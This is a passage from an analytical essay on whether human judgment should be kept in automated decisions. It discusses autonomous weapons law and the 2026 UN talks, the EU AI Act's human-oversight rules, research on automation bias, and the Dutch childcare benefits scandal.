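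Arkin gives good evidence of how soldiers behave, but little of how robots would. A robot that cannot tell a farmer with a shovel from a man with a rifle will kill the farmer even though it feels no fear or anger. Heyns conceded that robots would not act out of revenge and do not rape, so Arkin is probably right that they would commit fewer crimes of passion. However, commanders order some of the worst crimes in war, and whoever controls the robot may also be able to change its governor. Arkin's argument is most convincing for a disciplined army that wants to obey the law. It is less convincing for the dictator in *Losing Humanity*, against whom the soldiers' reluctance was the only safeguard.

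Neither side has shown whether soldiers spare more people out of compassion than they kill out of fear or anger. The comparison is difficult because there are hardly any records of people soldiers chose not to shoot. Arkin himself accepted a moratorium while researchers found out whether autonomous armed robots could do better than soldiers, but he opposed a ban.

### The Martens clause

If no treaty prohibits autonomous weapons, campaigners need another legal basis for saying that a machine may not decide to kill. Many rely on the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. Under this clause, in cases that treaties do not cover, people remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Later treaties repeat it, including the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which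 states have been discussing autonomous weapons.

*Heed the Call* (Human Rights Watch, 2018) argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate the Martens clause, a provision of international humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for human life. According to the report, humane treatment depends on compassion and on legal and ethical judgment, and machines lack both. Under the clause, this moral objection is also a legal one. The report also cites opinion surveys and statements by governments, religious leaders and scientists as evidence that public conscience opposes these weapons.

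Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies when a treaty says nothing. On a wider reading, judges can use it to interpret unclear rules. Human Rights Watch's argument is strongest on the widest reading, under which a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends humanity and public conscience. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said the clause had been effective in dealing with new military technology, but it did not conclude that nuclear weapons are unlawful in every circumstance. If the clause was not enough to prohibit nuclear weapons outright, it is unlikely to prohibit a weapon that might be more precise than a soldier.

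Public conscience is also hard to measure. In a 2018 Ipsos survey for the campaign against these weapons, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed them. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were less opposed when he told them the weapons would protect their own troops.

### Where the UN talks stood in late 2026

The weakness of the Martens clause is one reason campaigners want a treaty. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states that belong to the 1980 convention agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. A formal expert group followed, and in 2023 it received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

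By then many governments wanted to turn the draft into binding law. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 members. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. They failed because any member can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with members agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but not committing to binding rules. News'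 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will recommend the accord's legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible.

Reports differ about who blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, names the United States and Israel as well. A ban would make little difference unless it bound these countries, among others. For now, autonomous weapons are subject to the ordinary laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. No treaty requires a human to make these judgments.

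### Which value carries the argument

Arguments for keeping human judges rely mainly on fairness. Górski's argument depends on the court considering each side properly, the *Loomis* concurrence on a real process of reasoning, and much of Paar's on the link between reasons and decisions. Accountability comes next, as in the Italian rule that makes one official solely responsible. Judges show compassion, especially in sentencing, but the rules that reserve judgment to them hardly mention it. This may be because many lawyers are uneasy about judges who decide by sympathy, and because the rules have to apply to tax disputes as well as to sentencing.

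Procedural fairness, such as hearing the other side and giving reasons, has almost no role on the battlefield. A sniper does neither before he fires, so a robot that does neither takes nothing away from the person it kills. Compassion matters more, because in war it may be the only thing that protects someone whom the law allows soldiers to kill. But soldiers feel it unevenly, and many forms of killing left little room for it long before autonomous weapons existed, such as artillery fired from 20 kilometres away at people the crew could not see.

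Perhaps for this reason, campaigners now talk more about accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability among the dangers, but not a lack of compassion. The groups may not have given up the argument about compassion, since this is a short statement aimed at diplomats. Still, defence ministries are easier to persuade of the need for accountability than of the need for soldiers who can feel pity.

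The change of emphasis affects how much a treaty could justifiably prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Accountability supports the ban on unpredictable weapons, because a commander cannot fairly answer for an attack she could not have foreseen. It gives less support to the ban on weapons that target people. If a weapon reliably attacked only enemy soldiers within an area and period she had set, she could answer for the result much as she answers for artillery, a comparison Sparrow also accepted. Prohibiting that weapon too requires something like the principle in an ICRC statement quoted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, that humans must never hand "life-and-death decisions" over to machines. That principle rests on compassion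 or dignity, or on the respect that Susienka thinks a life-changing decision requires.

Consent also works differently in the two fields. A law that forbids automated judgments may override the wishes of the people it protects, such as two companies that would both accept a program's ruling, so its defenders need a reason beyond those companies' interests. The courts' role in developing the law and checking the government may provide one, though that reason is weaker for small private disputes. A ban on autonomous weapons overrides the wishes of armies, and nobody has asked the people the weapons would attack. But if Arkin turns out to be right, civilians near the fighting might prefer the robots, and it would be hard to tell them that their dignity requires human soldiers.

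## Whether a human reviewer supplies the missing values

Few laws go as far as Italy's rule for courts. Most let software recommend or even decide, and require a person to check the result. *Better together*, an article about fairness in the EU AI Act, identifies three claims behind this arrangement: that a human overseer can correct bias and error, can be held accountable, and can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. These are close to the three values that software supposedly lacks. The arrangement works only if officials have these values and keep applying them when their job is to check a machine's work.

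### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people for welfare benefits. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
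- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26(2), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces, the agency that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision specifies how long an overseer should spend on a case or how many of the system's errors she should catch. The duty to be aware of automation bias is especially light, because someone can be well aware of a bias and still have it.

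Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and in these areas a false match can lead to someone being detained.

These duties do not bind the benefits agency yet, because the delay to the AI Act covers them too. Under the European Union's amending regulation, they take effect in December 2027. Benefits systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the agency starts using its software in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it could have almost three more years to comply.

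### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests people can't do it reliably.

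People tend to reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to jail people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system, so making reviewers aware of it, as Article 14 provides for, may not achieve much.

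Part of the trouble is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Spotting them is harder than making the prediction themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseeing a system wears down the skills needed to oversee it, and that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare and difficult cases where they are needed most.

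Green's evidence better supports the claim that human reviewers often don't supply the missing values than the claim that they can't. He notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors. A judge who jails someone with a low risk score may also know something that the score leaves out, though this would not explain the racial difference.

Green's second objection, which would apply even if reviewers did well, is that requiring a human reviewer makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. His example is *Loomis*, in which the court relied on judges' discretion despite its doubts about COMPAS. Green finds the reasoning circular, because a score that may not change any sentence is useless, and one that improves sentencing must change some. The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, since a score could change the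 sentence in a few cases without being the only reason for it. But according to the judge, the score made no difference to Loomis's sentence.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. In the first of its two stages, the agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, whether to use one depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. An algorithm that has performed well could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people alone should make it. In cases between these two, people decide by default, and the agency may add an algorithm only if research shows that it helps them. If the plan includes a human reviewer, the agency must first test whether reviewers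 can do the job, ideally with ordinary people and then with practitioners.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council approves it.

Green had rigid algorithms in mind, so he might set a different limit for language models. His demand for tests still applies, because a flexible system can also fail in more ways, and its well-written reasons may sway a reviewer more easily than a number would.

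### What happens when people review AI advice

More recent experiments mostly support Green, but they reveal more than one kind of failure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its advice as those advised by a system designed to be fair.

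EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an early summary of the project, said that the participants had largely ignored the advice, although the result looks like blind deference. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't remove the influence of the participants' own prejudices. Reviewers like these fail as a safeguard because they don't distinguish good advice from bad and may add unfairness of their own.

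*BiasLab* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which the AI seems to have introduced the bias. Without AI, people chose job candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Because 90% is the maximum, the usual effect may have been smaller.

Extra work can also discourage reviewers from correcting the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which makes agreeing with the software the easiest way to finish a case.

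*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers the most encouraging evidence. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. A benefits officer has the expertise, but she may also have an incentive to rush if her manager counts how many cases she closes.

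### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Huq's worry that reviewing appeals can add more errors than it removes also applies to an official who checks every case. Suppose her agency's software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. She corrects 20 of those errors but also overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 28 new errors. The total number of errors rises from 50 to about 58.

To generalise, let $e$ be the software's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that she corrects, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

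$$c \times e > w \times (1-e).$$

With $e$ at 5% and $c$ at 40%, the official's review reduces total errors only if $w$ stays below about 2.1%. If the agency buys better software that makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the limit falls to about 0.4%, which very few people could manage. With bad software that makes 200 errors, she would correct 80 and add 24, reducing the total to 144. Her review therefore helps most when the software is so poor that the agency probably shouldn't be using it.

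This count leaves out the value of having a person who listened and can answer. If the official read the letter about the sick child, she can tell the mother what she made of it, explain the decision to a tribunal and apologise if she was wrong. If Susienka is right about the respect people deserve when a decision could change their lives, this benefits every claimant, including those whose decisions the software got right. That benefit might justify eight extra errors, depending on what they do to the people concerned. But claimants receive it only if the official really considered the letter. If she reviews 1,000 files in a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each, which is too little time to telephone the hospital.

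An auditor may also count mercy as a mistake. If the official accepts a late form from the claimant who was afraid to open her letter, the auditor might list that decision among the 28 wrongly overturned. Someone would have to read those files to find out whether the official was helping people in trouble or stopping the payments of claimants with foreign names.

### Apparent and actual control

Claimants can't easily tell whether an official considered their case or just clicked "confirm". Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask whether it matters if a human only seems to be involved. They count a person as involved only if she has meaningful discretion in particular cases. When a process looks human but a machine has full control, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after skeuomorphs, new objects made to look like the older things they replace. They call the opposite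 "faux automation", where a process looks automatic but people secretly make the decisions.

They argue that giving a false impression of human judgment harms individuals and the public. A claimant who thinks an official weighed her letter will try to persuade the official when she should be questioning the software. Voters can't debate whether to automate benefit decisions if they believe people still make them. The temptation to give this impression is strong, since Chen and colleagues found that a judge's glance at an algorithm's recommendation was enough to make a court seem fair.

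*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for real control. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human's reasons. "Tracing" requires that behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An official who clicks "confirm" on every refusal meets neither condition. Her reasons don't affect the decisions, and although her name is on the refusal letters, she may not understand how the software works.

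### The moral crumple zone

People in that position can still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

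One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice for an emergency in which they suddenly had to take control.

Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to use it in a city with a large Black population, even though it was known to have low accuracy on Black faces.

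The officers were partly to blame, since a more careful investigation would probably have cleared the man. The objection is to blaming only them. Italy's rule that one official is solely responsible for a decision could also create a crumple zone if that official had no say over which software to use and no time to check it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials and judges were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which critics often present as a failure of algorithms. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month.

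Much of the harshness came from the statute and the way the authority read it. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole allowance. A mother who received €10,000 towards care that cost €12,000, but had receipts for only €11,500, might have to repay the full €10,000. The law had no general hardship clause to prevent this.

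The risk model influenced whom the authority suspected. From 2013 it scored applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they could not assess the reason for suspicion. However, the model did not create the all-or-nothing rule, and investigators also targeted families without using the model, for example because they all used the same childcare agency.

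Officials stopped payments before parents could defend themselves. They also labelled many parents' conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, and refused them a normal repayment plan on that basis. At least one person inside the authority, the legal adviser Sandra Palmen, objected. She wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of families wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

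The courts could have stopped this, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. It then decided that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount, so the statute had never been as strict as the officials and judges believed. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict approach for too long.

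Most of these parents needed only equity, not mercy in the strict sense, since no sensible lawmaker would want a family to lose €10,000 over €500. Human officials and judges could feel compassion and had the chance to act on it, but for years most of them did not do so in a way that helped the parents. This is strong evidence against assuming that a human in the process will supply the values the software lacks.

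The case is not evidence that software would have done better, since a language model told to apply the rule strictly would probably have demanded the €10,000 too. People, including a lawyer for some of the families, journalists and two members of parliament, also exposed the scandal, but they did so from outside the process. The case is awkward for Green as well, because Dutch politicians had pressed for tough action against benefit fraud, so an elected body might well have approved the system.

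### When review could be real

Time is the easiest condition to check. An official with 1,000 files a week can't review them properly, but if the agency sent her only 100, she would have 24 minutes for each. The agency could send her the cases in which the letter mentions illness or the software's answer changes when someone rewords the question. Other claimants would get a human reader only if they asked for one, so the agency would have to tell them that.

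She also needs information about the case and the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing the overseer, at the moment of decision, how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are. The Dutch officials had none of this information. Since explanations can also make people trust bad advice, she should have evidence that does not come from the software, such as the original letter or a phone call. Green thinks it is promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation.

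A reviewer who may only check whether the software applied a rule correctly will confirm unjust decisions if the rule itself is unreasonable, as it was in the Netherlands. She also needs legal power to depart from the rule in cases of hardship, a power the Dutch parliament added in 2020. To limit favouritism, she could record her reasons, and a colleague could compare her exceptions across claimants. But if only exceptions need reasons, she will make fewer of them, so refusing an exception should take at least as much work as granting one.

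Finally, the reviewer needs protection when she overrides the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that doing so should not hurt her career when she works under a productivity target. Palmen's memo suggests that protection must go further. An official who sees the same injustice in fifty files can correct those fifty, but she also needs a way to report it to someone who can't simply ignore her report, such as an ombudsman.

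An agency can partly test whether a reviewer supplies the missing values by mixing files with known answers into her normal work, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. After a few hundred of these files, it could reasonably estimate how many wrong recommendations she corrects and how many right ones she overturns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also treats oversight quality as something to measure while the system is in use. The test files can't show whether she listens to real claimants, but her call records and case notes would give some idea.
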